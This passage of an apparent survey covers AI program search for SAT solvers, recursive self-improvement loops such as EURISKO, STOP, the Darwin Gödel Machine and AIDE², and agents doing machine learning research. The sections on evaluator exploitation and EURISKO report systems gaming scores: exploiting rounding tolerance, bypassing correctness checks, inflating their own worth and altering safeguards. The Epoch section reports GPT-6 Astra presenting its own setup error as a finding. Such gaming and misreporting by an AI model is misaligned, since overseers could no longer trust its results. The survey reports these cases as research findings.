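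Akiba (2025), a researcher at Sakana AI, describes a case in which people learned from the winning program. Akiba's team had to map an unknown maze in a programming contest and translated the clues into a SAT formula. Starting from that translation, ShinkaEvolve tried 320 versions for about $60 and cut the solving time for a 24-room maze from 127 seconds to 13.

The original translation used variables such as "door 1 of room A leads to door 2 of room B". ShinkaEvolve added variables for whether door 1 of room A leads to room B at all, so the solver could settle the connections between rooms before the exact doors. The team later applied the same idea by hand to other problems.

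### AutoSAT and SATLUTION

SAT solvers are a harder test for program search, because they are large programs that experts have refined for decades. In *AutoSAT* (2026), Yiwen Sun, Furong Ye and colleagues had language models rewrite individual heuristics in EasySAT, a simple clause-learning solver, because writing a complete modern solver was impractical for the models they used. The result beat MiniSat, including tuned versions, on 12 of 19 sets of problems, but beat the far stronger Kissat, including tuned versions, on only 4.

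*AutoSAT* compares new code with tuned parameters, a control that many papers leave out. However, the heuristics were specialised, and people had chosen which ones the model could change. The group's next system, AutoModSAT, had the same restriction and could change at most nine heuristics (*Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models*, 2025).

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, removed this restriction. Their system, SATLUTION, edits entire solvers with tens of thousands of lines of code. The researchers, most of them at Nvidia, gave it five solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition as seeds, and at least four of these build on Kissat. They ran about 70 cycles, each with the same main steps:

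1. A planning agent reviews the code and earlier results and decides what to change.
2. A coding agent makes the changes.
3. The system compiles the new solver and runs it on 115 easy formulas to catch crashes and obvious mistakes.
4. It runs the solver on harder formulas with known answers and checks every assignment and proof.
5. If the solver passes, 800 computer nodes run it on all 400 formulas from the 2024 competition, which takes about an hour.

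Seventy such runs add up to about 56,000 node-hours, or a little over six node-years. In 2013, the Configurable SAT Solver Challenge used a similar number of processor-years to tune its solvers, although a node can contain several processors.

People wrote the evaluator, most of the feedback and an initial set of rules. The rules explained basic SAT techniques, required proofs, banned special treatment of particular formulas, and made the agents record the reasons for each change. After each cycle, the agents could add rules of their own, for example to ban a pattern that had just caused a crash.

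The human rules seem to have mattered a lot. In an early trial without them, 7 of 20 cycles failed and another 8 produced much worse solvers. In the main run, about a third of the cycles (24) produced versions that crashed on some formulas, failed a check or became much slower. The two runs may have differed in other ways, but Yu and colleagues also found that agents that relied only on rules they had written themselves consistently did worse.

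The table compares the three best SATLUTION solvers with the top two entrants in the 2025 competition. Yu and colleagues ran all five on their own computers, which were somewhat faster than the official ones.

| Solver | Instances solved, 2025 set | Official result |
|---|---|---|
| SATLUTION, best | 347 | – |
| SATLUTION, second | 345 | – |
| SATLUTION, third | 344 | – |
| AE-Kissat-MAB, 2025 winner | 334 | 327 |
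| kissat-public, second place | 331 | 321 |

SATLUTION had used only the 2024 formulas, so these scores measure performance on unseen problems. If the researchers picked the three solvers by their 2025 scores, luck will have raised those scores slightly. Still, the lead of 13 instances is larger than the gap of 10 between first and third place in the official results.

It is less clear that this was a victory over human designers. Yu and colleagues describe the 2025 winner as human-designed, but *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2026) points out that its developers also used language models to optimise it. The runner-up is probably the better human baseline, and SATLUTION beat it by 16 instances.

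SATLUTION made most of its progress early, improving quickly in the first 5 to 10 cycles, partly by combining the strengths of its five seeds. Later changes helped less, and it took about 50 cycles to overtake the 2025 winner on the 2024 formulas. Many of the later changes let the solver adjust its strategy while it runs. For example, it tracks which way of learning clauses has worked best so far and uses it more often. SAT researchers already knew such methods. By the end, the agents had added over 10,000 lines of code, and the changes were so entangled that SATLUTION's developers could not measure what each one contributed.

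The agents also followed whatever score they received. While the main score was the number of solved formulas, they concentrated on unsatisfiable ones. The researchers withheld PAR-2, the competition's score, which also rewards speed, until cycle 33 because they worried that the agents would find tricks to exploit it. Once the agents had PAR-2, they shifted to satisfiable formulas.

### AI-written solvers in the 2026 competition

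Every track of the 2026 SAT Competition had separate categories for AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers, according to the competition's *Competition Tracks*. These solvers could win their own awards but not the regular prizes.

Green and colleagues report that a solver they assembled from more than 100 AI-written specialists won "the SAT track". This probably refers to a ranking on satisfiable formulas, and under the rules the prize should have been one of the separate AI awards. The combination of Kissat and Satsuma won the main track overall. The University of Freiburg's *FLoC 2026 Olympics Medals* reports that the organisers also gave Armin Biere, Kissat's main developer, an award for open-source solvers that many past winners were based on.

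The study behind the specialists is more informative than the prize. Green and colleagues took 189 families of SAT formulas and had a coding agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol write a new solver for each family. The agent saw 80% of the formulas and had up to two hours of working time and ten test runs. An average run cost $37. The researchers compared each new solver with whichever of four recent competition winners did best on that family.

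On unseen formulas, the specialists were faster in 64% of the families. The average score improved 12-fold, or 5-fold including the time needed to check the answers. In one family, including that time turned a 917-fold improvement into a loss, because the specialist quickly produced proofs that took very long to verify.

Many specialists hardly work like SAT solvers. In one family of problems, the question is whether a certain number of rooks fit on a chessboard without attacking each other. A general solver works only with the thousands of clauses that encode the problem. The specialist detects the chessboard structure in those clauses and shows that there are more rooks than rows. But Green and colleagues found no new algorithms in the specialists. The agent had picked suitable methods from the published literature and implemented them well.

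This goes further than tuning, because the agents chose the algorithm as well as its settings. As with tuning, though, the gain depended mostly on the family, and more effort helped only moderately. The agents' first attempts cost about $11 and improved the score 1.7-fold on average, while full runs improved it 4.4-fold.

The gains also shrank in practical use. The specialists beat the built-in tools on new tasks in only two of five real systems that rely on SAT or related solvers. In one of those two, the specialist could handle only half of the new cases.

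### Starting code, search method and luck

Human work enters program search mainly through the starting code. In *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much that code matters by having four coding agents, one based on GPT-6 Astra, improve existing solvers and write new ones from scratch. The tasks ranged from scheduling jobs on a row of machines to industrial problems from the ROADEF competitions.

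When the agents started from a good solver, they often improved it, and the gains carried over to new instances in several areas. Starting from scratch, they beat the human-designed algorithms they were compared with on the scheduling problem, but remained far behind expert solvers on the travelling salesman problem and two of the industrial problems. This fits Green and colleagues' result, because writing a solver for a narrow family of problems is much easier than matching a mature general one.

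One of Lv and colleagues' starting points was EAX, a very strong program for finding short round trips. The agents improved it, but no more than a simple change to its parameters did. Without this comparison, their gain could easily have been mistaken for an improvement to the algorithm itself.

The search procedure seems to matter less than its designers expected. In tests by Gideoni and colleagues, plain repeated sampling often did as well as elaborate systems. But in DeepMind's own tests on two tasks, AlphaEvolve did worse without evolution, without rich prompts or with only a small model. Lv and colleagues compared OpenEvolve, which follows a fixed procedure, with coding agents that plan their own work. With the same language model, OpenEvolve did better on the scheduling problem and the agent did better on EAX. Evolution may help mainly in long searches on hard tasks, but nobody has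 tested this systematically.

Giving a language model information about the task can help as much as improving the search. In *Automated Algorithm Design for Auto-Tuning Optimizers*, Willemsen, van Stein and van Werkhoven (2025) had language models write search algorithms for tuning programs on graphics processors, the kind of job ATLAS did for matrix multiplication. The best algorithms scored 72% higher on average than existing methods. Describing the application and its search space in the prompt improved performance by 15 to 31%. People still defined the options the algorithms searched.

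Luck can affect a search's results even more. In *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026) used language models to improve a SAT solver based on a simulated physical system. They ran one search twice with the same settings and scoring rule. The starting solver could handle formulas with 453 variables. The best solver from the first run could handle 2,560, and the best from the second only 640. Many papers on program search report only one or a few runs, so the differences between methods may be mostly due to chance.

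### Candidates that exploit the evaluator

The scoring rule can also block progress. Zhang and colleagues scored solvers by the share of small formulas they could solve, and 62 new designs brought no improvement on larger formulas. In other cases, the score rises but the result is worthless.

Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner ran into this problem when they tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems in 2025. One task was to arrange points so that each has several others at exactly the same distance. The evaluator allowed for tiny rounding errors, so AlphaEvolve placed many of the points so close together that the evaluator could not tell the distances apart. In February 2025 Sakana AI announced that an AI system had made programs for Nvidia chips 10 to 100 times faster. The company soon admitted that the system had found a flaw in the test code that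 let some programs avoid the check for correct results.

SAT has unusually good protection against this, because a separate program can verify every answer. Without the human rules, SATLUTION's agents wrote solvers that stopped early and guessed that a formula was satisfiable, and the checks caught them. Checking answers does not catch every kind of cheating, however, because a solver could store the correct answers to known formulas. Green and colleagues therefore reviewed the record of every agent run and the solver it produced. They found that seven runs had broken the rules, and they repeated those runs.

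### The 3SUM and shortest-paths result

All of these searches depended on a score that rises in small steps. In October 2026 an AI system made a discovery that a search guided by such a score would probably have missed.

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, as −5, 1 and 4 do. A simple method sorts the list and then, for each number, searches inward from both ends for two others that bring the total to zero. For n numbers this takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points of a network, and the standard method takes about n³ steps for n points. Computer scientists had found slightly faster methods for both problems, but many believed that the exponents 2 and 3 could not be lowered.

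Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams refuted both hypotheses in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (October 2026), with exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995. Vassilevska Williams wrote in a note that an internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which she and Alman then simplified and strengthened.

The practical gain is close to zero. Going from n² to n^1.9992 divides the number of steps by n^0.0008, which is only about 1.02 for a list of a billion numbers. The list would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers to halve the number of steps, even ignoring any extra work the new method needs per step. A program search that measured running time would almost certainly have discarded the method.

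For theory, the result is far more important than any of the faster solvers. Researchers had used the two hypotheses to argue that many other problems could not be solved much faster, and those arguments no longer hold. Some problems, such as finding three points in a network whose links have a negative total length, are equivalent to all-pairs shortest paths, so they also get slightly faster algorithms. For others, such as checking whether three of n points lie on a line, the main evidence that they are hard is gone.

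The exponents may well fall further now that people know they can be lowered. After Strassen's discovery, researchers lowered the exponent for matrix multiplication from 2.81 to about 2.37 over several decades. However, the methods with the lowest exponents are still too slow for any matrix that people use.

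## Improvement tools applied to themselves, 1981 to 2026

A few researchers have applied an improvement tool to its own settings or code, hoping that the better tool would then improve itself further. Such a loop could continue without more people, so it matters far more for forecasts than any single speedup. By contrast, FunSearch did not get better at searching when it found a good rule for packing bins, and a faster SAT solver doesn't help anyone write the next one.

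### The test for recursive gain

The blog post *Recursive Self-Improvement* defines the term as a loop in which a system makes a lasting change that improves both its future performance and its ability to make further improvements. The second requirement is harder to meet. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* that repeated optimization alone does not establish recursive improvement. For example, ParamILS can spend a month finding faster and faster settings for a solver without changing itself.

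The test is therefore whether an improved improver makes the next improvement larger, or cheaper, than the last one. Suppose the first round makes a tool 10% better and each later round gains half as much as the one before. The total settles at

1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21,

or 21%, and the first three rounds alone bring 18%. If every round gains 10%, ten rounds give a factor of 2.6 and twenty give 6.7. Cost matters just as much. If each round gains 10% but takes twice as long as the last, the tenth round takes 512 times as long as the first, and progress per year all but stops.

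A rising score doesn't show that the improver itself has become better, because an improver that never changes can make steady gains while easy improvements remain. A better improver can also make smaller gains once the easy ones are gone. Very few people have run a clean experiment, which gives the old and new improvers the same starting program and the same budget and compares how far each gets.

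### EURISKO

Douglas Lenat's program AM, from the 1970s, found mathematical concepts by following heuristics, but it could not invent heuristics for the new fields it reached. Its successor, EURISKO, treated heuristics as concepts like any other, so one heuristic could modify another. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes a rule that advised generalising anything that had often worked. The program applied this rule to a successful heuristic, replacing an "and" between the heuristic's conditions with "or". Its conditions were then met much more often, but it never proved relevant. The program deleted the new version and adopted a rule against making that replacement in a heuristic's conditions.

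EURISKO became famous for playing Traveller, a war game in which players spend a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships under more than 100 pages of rules. EURISKO simulated battles between fleets and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules. Most players brought about 20 large ships with huge guns. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons, and it won the national tournament in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a different fleet.

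Some of what EURISKO learned in the first year helped in the second. One of its rules was to choose nearly extreme values, and with this rule it quickly designed a ship that played a key part in the 1982 fleet. This is the closest EURISKO came to passing the test. But Lenat did not measure how long the second design would have taken without the rule. He also intervened after every 12 hours or so of computing, deleting bad heuristics and rewarding good ones, and he credited the win about 60% to himself and 40% to EURISKO.

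EURISKO also produced heuristics that cheated. One soon reached a worth of 999, almost the maximum, by adding its name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule made a valuable conjecture. The heuristics could change any safeguard Lenat wrote, so he finally had to create a small part of the program that they could not modify. EURISKO could also rewrite the code that controlled its search, but this always produced bugs.

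In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown trace the difficulty of inventing heuristics to how a program represents them. AM represented mathematical concepts as short programs in Lisp, and because Lisp is closely tied to mathematics, a small change to a program often produced another meaningful concept. Heuristics could run to more than a page of code, and a small change usually broke them. Lenat then divided each heuristic into many labelled parts, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3, and changes began to produce useful heuristics.

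This helped only up to a point. EURISKO needed a new kind of part for roughly every seven heuristics it found. In about 500 hours on mathematics, it found 11 valuable heuristics, none of them both powerful and specific to the field. It exhausted its search space, as later tuning programs did, and people did most of the work of enlarging that space. Haase (1987) observed in *Discovery Systems* that the automated super-mathematicians AM had seemed to promise never appeared. Others could check little of this for decades. According to White_Flame in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO (+Traveller?) found*, Lenat kept EURISKO's code private and later said he had no copy.

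### Tuners that tuned themselves

Solver tuners have parameters too, so their builders could repeat the experiment by running a tuner on itself. In 2009 Frank Hutter and colleagues used ParamILS to set four of its own parameters, including how often it restarts and how many values it changes at random when it leaves a local optimum. The new settings were at best slightly better than the ones the team had chosen by hand.

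Tuning a tuner takes a lot of computing because each test is a whole tuning run. If one run takes two days, testing 100 settings of the tuner on ten problems takes 2,000 days of computing. In 2017 Nguyen Dang, Leslie Pérez Cáceres and colleagues avoided this by replacing the real solvers with models that predict their performance. They used irace to tune irace and found settings that improved on its defaults.

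Marius Lindauer and colleagues did something similar for Bayesian optimization in 2019. Tuning the optimizer's own settings helped it find good solutions sooner. The tuned settings also worked on similar problems and, in part, on quite different ones.

None of these gains came close to the 500-fold speedup that ParamILS had achieved on Spear, and none of the three groups seems to have used the tuned tuner for a second round. They had little reason to, because a tuner with four parameters can be improved only so far, and once someone has found a good setting, a slightly better tuner will mostly find it again. Further progress needed new ideas for the tuner, and these came from people. SMAC's designers, for example, replaced one-at-a-time parameter changes with a predictive model.

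### Optimizers that train optimizers

Learned optimizers such as VeLO are neural networks, so in principle they can train new versions of themselves. Luke Metz and colleagues did this in 2020 with an optimizer that had learned from thousands of small tasks. In 2021, Metz and others started with a population of optimizers with random weights and had them train one another, without any human-designed optimizer. Progress was slow at first and sped up as the optimizers improved.

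This is real evidence of positive feedback, as the test requires. But an optimizer with random weights is almost useless, so it can make a lot of easy progress before it matches Adam. Acceleration over that range doesn't mean that two optimizers already as good as Adam would keep speeding each other up. VeLO's trouble with large models suggests that a good optimizer is much harder to improve than a bad one.

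### Agents that rewrite their own code

Language models changed what such a loop can alter. An agent consists of a model and a "harness", the surrounding code that controls what input the model gets, which tools it can use and which attempts to keep. The harness is an ordinary program, and agents are good at editing programs, so they can edit it too.

STOP, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2023, started with a short program called an improver. Given some code and a way to score it, the improver prompts a language model for several better versions and returns the best one. The researchers then gave the improver its own code, scoring each version by how well it improved solutions to other problems. GPT-4 proposed search methods such as genetic algorithms and beam search, which keeps several promising candidates at once.

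After a few rounds, the researchers tested the final improver on five new problems, and it beat the original on all of them. On one satisfiability task the score rose from 21% to 75%, but on an assignment problem it rose only from 20.6% to 22.1%. The same loop produced a better improver with GPT-4, but with the weaker GPT-3.5 the improver got worse from round to round.

In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025), Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison let a coding agent edit its own harness. Its success rate on a sample of real software problems rose from 17% to 53%. They hoped that gains would compound, as better coding helped the agent make better edits in later rounds, but a rising score alone isn't enough to confirm that.

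The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, provides better evidence. As Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* explains, its name comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel Machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impractical, so the newer system tests each change instead. It repeats four steps:

1. It picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
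2. That agent examines its own failures and rewrites its own code.
3. The system tests the new agent on programming problems.
4. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it is worse than its parent.

Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score on the benchmark SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%. In a control where the original agent made all the changes, the best score was only 39%. This comparison comes close to isolating the effect of letting improved agents make the changes, and the 11-point difference suggests that they were better at improving agents than the original was. But one run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000, so the comparison rests on very few runs, and luck could explain part of the difference.

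A follow-up, the Huxley Gödel Machine, found that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will become, so it chose parents by the success of their descendants instead. Doing a task well and improving the program that does it are evidently different skills, even for coding agents.

### AIDE²

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI that applies the idea to agents that do machine learning research. AIDE² has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent improves code for tasks such as training a model, within a fixed dollar budget. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the first agent's harness and keeps the change if the average score rises on test data that the inner agent never sees.

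In eight days without human help, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 that Weco's own product received after people had developed it over two years. In two further runs, the agent kept two and four rewrites.

The final agent no longer builds only on its best solution so far. It divides its effort among five general strategies, and every five steps it tries to improve the best solution with a different strategy. It also gives the model short summaries instead of the full history, which made the typical prompt 7 to 50 times shorter and left money for more attempts. Another change, a rule meant to avoid picking solutions that scored well by luck, never altered a choice in the held-out runs.

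The gains carried over to new tasks. The final agent matched or beat the human-built one on four outside benchmarks, including weather forecasting, which none of the selection tasks resembled. The version from step 47 did better than the final agent on two of the four, so the later rounds didn't improve results on every benchmark.

The agents also became less prone to reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without achieving the intended goal. The researchers asked them to speed up individual chip programs, then checked whether the programs were still faster inside a real training job. Reward hacking fell from 55% for the first agent to 32% for the last, compared with 39% for the human-built agent. There were only 38 cases, so the difference between the last agent and the human-built one is about three cases.

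Later rounds were not faster. The first two improvements came within six steps, and the other five took 79 more. This is weak evidence about recursive gain, though, because Weco's human-built agent proposed all the changes, and the agents it improved did none of the research.

Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran a separate "ignition test". They started from the agent of step 47 and ran the outer loop for 50 more steps, three times with that agent in charge and three times with the human-built one. The final grades averaged 0.780 with the self-improved agent and 0.782 with the human-built one. The self-improved agent got close to its final level after about 20 steps, while the human-built one needed about 40. If that difference held up, it would halve the cost of a round, which would be enough to pass the test on cost. The researchers call the result inconclusive because each agent had only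 three runs, and they found more runs too expensive.

### The cost of checking each change

Evaluation is the main reason for that expense. One agent can propose a rewrite quickly, but grading it means running the new agent on a whole set of research tasks, several times because the results are noisy.

In *The RSI Tax*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) measured this cost in the text tokens that the models read and write. They ran agents through a series of 105 changes to software projects and a series of 89 command-line tasks, each with two language models. Meta-Harness and RRSI rewrite the harness, and EvoSkill writes reusable instructions. The researchers compared these methods with an agent that never learns and one that only keeps a short note about its past failures. Most methods could update the agent after every four tasks.

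The table gives averages and totals over the four combinations of model and series. The last two columns are shares of the tokens spent on improvement.

| Method | Tasks solved | Tokens (billions) | Spent on checking | Spent on changes never used later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 54.5% | 0.93 | – | – |
| Short note | 59.2% | 0.95 | 0% | 0% |
| Meta-Harness | 57.1% | 2.55 | 74.8% | 52.8% |
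| EvoSkill | 55.4% | 3.04 | 78.1% | 37.9% |
| RRSI | 55.0% | 2.73 | 93.6% | 23.7% |

The note did at least as well as the three elaborate methods in every combination and used 66 to 71% fewer tokens on average. The checks used many tokens because each one reruns the agent on earlier tasks, often for several candidates. In one series, EvoSkill used 497 million tokens re-testing old versions and 182 million doing the tasks.

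An improvement that uses many tokens can still save tokens overall if people use it long enough. On the command-line jobs with one of the models, Meta-Harness used 578 million tokens on improvement, and its agent needed about 0.34 million fewer tokens per task than the agent with the note. The savings would match the tokens used on improvement after about 1,700 tasks, provided the agent stopped updating and kept its advantage, but the series had only 89 tasks. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to RRSI and EvoSkill, whose developers designed them for one long search before use. Zhang and colleagues also ran each series in only one order.

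Some groups are trying to do less testing. An overview by the Chinese outlet Huxiu, *递归自我改进* (2026), describes ELITE, which reads the code of several candidates and combines their best ideas without testing each candidate on tasks. It raised a coding agent's score on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin and Huxley Gödel Machines reached 86.7% and 88.3% but took 8.8 and 3.2 times as long. Reducing the resources each round needs is one of the two ways to pass the test, so the time ELITE saves may matter more than the last few points of accuracy.

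### Bounded loops or a general improver

Many researchers regard all of these loops as bounded. People choose the tasks, define the score and decide which code the agent may change, and the language model usually stays fixed. A better harness can bring out abilities the model already has, much as tuning brought out speed that CPLEX's developers had built in, but eventually little is left to bring out. A second overview, Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), concludes that lasting changes and closed loops exist, but that there isn't enough public evidence that improved systems are better at making the next improvement. A researcher interviewed by Der Spiegel (2026) points to weak self-evaluation. If an AI can't tell whether its new version is better, the loop may stop after one round.

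The reply is that coding agents, unlike the earlier tools, improve themselves with the same skills they use in their ordinary work. ParamILS was good at tuning solvers, but that skill was of little use for redesigning ParamILS, and EURISKO broke its control code whenever it edited that code. A coding agent does both jobs by reading code, finding faults and running experiments. Gains in its ordinary work can therefore make it better at improving itself, and the control in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment suggests that some gains do this. AIDE²'s gains on its selection tasks also transferred to weather forecasting, which suggests that AIDE² learned something more general than a good setting for one benchmark.

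The underlying model can change too. AlphaEvolve has already made training Gemini, the model it runs on, slightly more efficient. Huxiu's November overview also describes an experiment called Self-Rewriting, in which a 27-billion-parameter model edited its own weights. It improved for eight consecutive rounds and gained 6.6 percentage points on unseen mathematics problems, while smaller models gained nothing or got worse. As with STOP, the loop needed a sufficiently capable model.

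The reply is convincing about the mechanism but not yet about its strength. Feedback can exist and still fade, as in the example where each round gains half as much as the last. Telling fading gains from steady ones would require repeating the ignition test over several generations of agents, with enough runs to detect a difference of a few percent. At current prices, that would cost far more than the eight-day run.

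## AI agents in machine learning research, 2024 to 2026

Most research agents are given an ordinary machine learning problem, such as training a better model on a fixed budget, rather than the task of rewriting themselves. Older tools for such problems, such as Auto-WEKA, could search only the options that people had specified. An agent built on a language model can read papers and the training code, choose and write a change, run the experiment and use the result to plan the next one. It can also add a setting that nobody had thought of, so the search space can grow during the search.

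It is unclear whether agents make much use of this freedom. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026), which analyzes 10,000 agent experiments, points out that agents would offer little beyond the classical tools if they only adjusted numbers within a fixed architecture.

### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a small program with which a coding agent improves the training of a small language model. It has three main files. The first prepares the data and scores the model, and the agent may not change it. The second, about 630 lines long, contains the network, the optimizer and the training loop, and the agent may change anything in it. In the third, a person explains in plain English what the agent should explore and what it should avoid. Data Science Dojo describes the loop in five steps:

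1. The agent reads the instructions and the whole training file.
2. It decides on a change and edits the file.
3. It trains the new version for five minutes.
4. It reads the score and the peak memory use from a log.
5. It keeps the change if the score improved, and otherwise restores the previous version.

The score is the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of unseen text using the model's predictions, and lower scores are better. At 1 bit per byte, the model typically gives the correct next byte a probability of one half. As Garry's List explains, the measure doesn't depend on the size of the model's vocabulary, so it can fairly compare quite different designs.

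Five-minute runs allow about 100 experiments in a night, but the agent will miss changes that help only in long training runs. Still, Karpathy reported that in two days and about 700 experiments the agent found roughly 20 changes that also improved a larger model. Together they cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Karpathy had already tuned this code by hand for a long time, so a further 11% reduction is a good result. Some of the changes corrected oversights, such as badly chosen optimizer settings.

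### Agents against classical tuners

SMAC and related methods also correct badly chosen settings. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, therefore ran both LLM-based and classical methods on autoresearch. The researchers included Frank Hutter, who had helped develop ParamILS and SMAC. A script extracted 14 settings from Karpathy's training file, and people chose a range for each. Every method had 24 hours of training time on the same type of graphics processor, and the researchers repeated each search three times.

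The researchers tested two kinds of agent. One could only pick values for the 14 settings, and the other could rewrite the training file. Among the classical methods, TPE divides earlier trials into good and bad and tries settings that are common among the good and rare among the bad. CMA-ES draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, which it moves and reshapes toward the better candidates. The researchers also built a hybrid, Centaur, in which CMA-ES proposes every candidate but a language model may replace the proposal in 30% of the trials.

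The table shows the average best score. All searches started from about 0.991. The last column gives the share of trials that failed, mostly because the model needed too much memory.

| Method | Language model | Bits per byte | Failed trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 17% |
| Centaur | Qwen3.5, 27 billion parameters | 0.9763 | 15% |
| TPE | – | 0.9768 | 11% |
| Agent editing code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 | 5% |
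| SMAC | – | 0.9778 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | – | 0.9785 | 16% |
| Agent editing code | Qwen3.5, 27 billion parameters | 0.9814 | 12% |
| Random search | – | 0.9873 | 56% |
| Agent limited to 14 settings | Qwen3.5, 27 billion parameters | 0.9904 | 1% |

The agent limited to 14 settings did worse than random search because it made tiny changes and stayed close to where it had started, which also explains why it almost never ran out of memory. Two other methods based on language models failed in 48% and 61% of their trials, about as often as random search, even though they were given the full history of failures. Classical tuners store what they have learned in numbers that they update after every trial, while these models had to infer it again each time from a long list of results.

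The language model's main advantage was its knowledge of how such networks work. In one trial, CMA-ES proposed a batch of 133,143 tokens and full-length attention in every layer. The model changed the batch to 131,072 tokens, a power of two that suits the hardware, and switched to a form of attention that needs less compute. The result was the best so far. But the hybrid worked only while CMA-ES made most of the choices. When the 27-billion-parameter model made 80% of them, the score worsened to 0.9902.

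Ferreira and colleagues conclude that language models complement classical tuners rather than replace them. This is convincing for the weaker models but less so for Opus 4.6, since its code-editing agent trailed TPE by 0.0002, while each method's results varied by about ten times as much between runs. The agent also beat SMAC and CMA-ES. The agents could not look anything up, and several generations of stronger models have appeared since. However, the comparison favoured the agents by leaving out the time the language models took to respond.

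*When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2026), another budget-matched study, reports that a language model tuning models for tabular data appears to learn quickly mainly because it starts from a good default. Its own proposals added at most 0.4 percentage points in cross-validation and produced no measurable gain on held-out data. Classical search from the same default caught up within a few trials and then did better.

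How well the models tune also varies with the task. *AgentHPOBench* (2026) reports twelve language models' results as percentages of a reference result. After five rounds of changes to a language model's pretraining, all twelve scored between 76% and 80%. On a task called "room selector tuning", they ranged from 0% to 139%.

All these comparisons use problems that suit classical tuners because they have few settings and a quick, reliable score. A tuner can't add a missing component, so agents' ability to do that needs to be compared with people's.

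### Agents against human experts

In November 2024 the nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI models, published RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended research tasks such as speeding up a program for graphics processors or reducing a model's loss. Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts. The agents tried ideas much faster than people, and the best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had a total of two hours per task. The experts gained more from additional time. They were slightly ahead with eight hours and scored twice as high as the agents with 32 hours spread over several attempts.

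Those agents are now two years old. METR later included the RE-Bench tasks in its larger test suite. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that this suite was nearly saturated by March 2026. RE-Bench is therefore no longer very informative about the best models.

OpenAI's MLE-bench, released in October 2024, tests AI agents on 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a dataset. It compares the agents' results with those of the human competitors on the original leaderboards. The best of the first agents combined OpenAI's o1-preview with AIDE, a research agent from Weco AI, which also made AIDE². It would have won at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of the competitions. By the end of 2025, the best agents would have done so in about half.

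Winning medals in this setting is less like competing against experts than it sounds. The human contestants often had months to work, which favours them, but many entered casually and all were limited to the tools of their time. Winners often publish their solutions, so a language model may have seen them in training.

The contest to train a small language model quickly makes copying easier to control. In 2025 Bingchen Zhao and colleagues gave agents the code for one record and asked them to reproduce the next. Most of the agents recovered only part of the speedup, even with detailed hints. In Prime Intellect's offline tests, Claude Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap to the human record. Its task was different, but agents have clearly improved a great deal at this kind of work.

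### Research work at Epoch AI

Each of these tests supplies the question and the score. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, instead tested models on its own daily work, including planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. Its staff graded the results by the standards they apply to each other's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026) that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

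GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. This kind of mistake is especially relevant to automated research because it is harder to notice than a crash. The experiment still produces a tidy result, so no one will find the mistake unless they suspect the experiment.

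The models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into feasible experiments. They did better on well-defined work such as coding. Epoch had removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time and staff had begun to delegate it. Someone still has to find and fix the mistakes in each result, so an average of 65% doesn't mean that 65% of the work can be done without people.

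A second round followed in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference could be the most serious weakness for automation, since a research agent without an outside score has to judge its own results. AIDE² didn't have to judge its own results because its outer loop kept a change only if a test score rose.

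Epoch's test is small and reflects one organisation's tastes. The gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra is still informative, because a forecaster using only the benchmark index would have expected no gap.

### Time horizons and the problem of measurement

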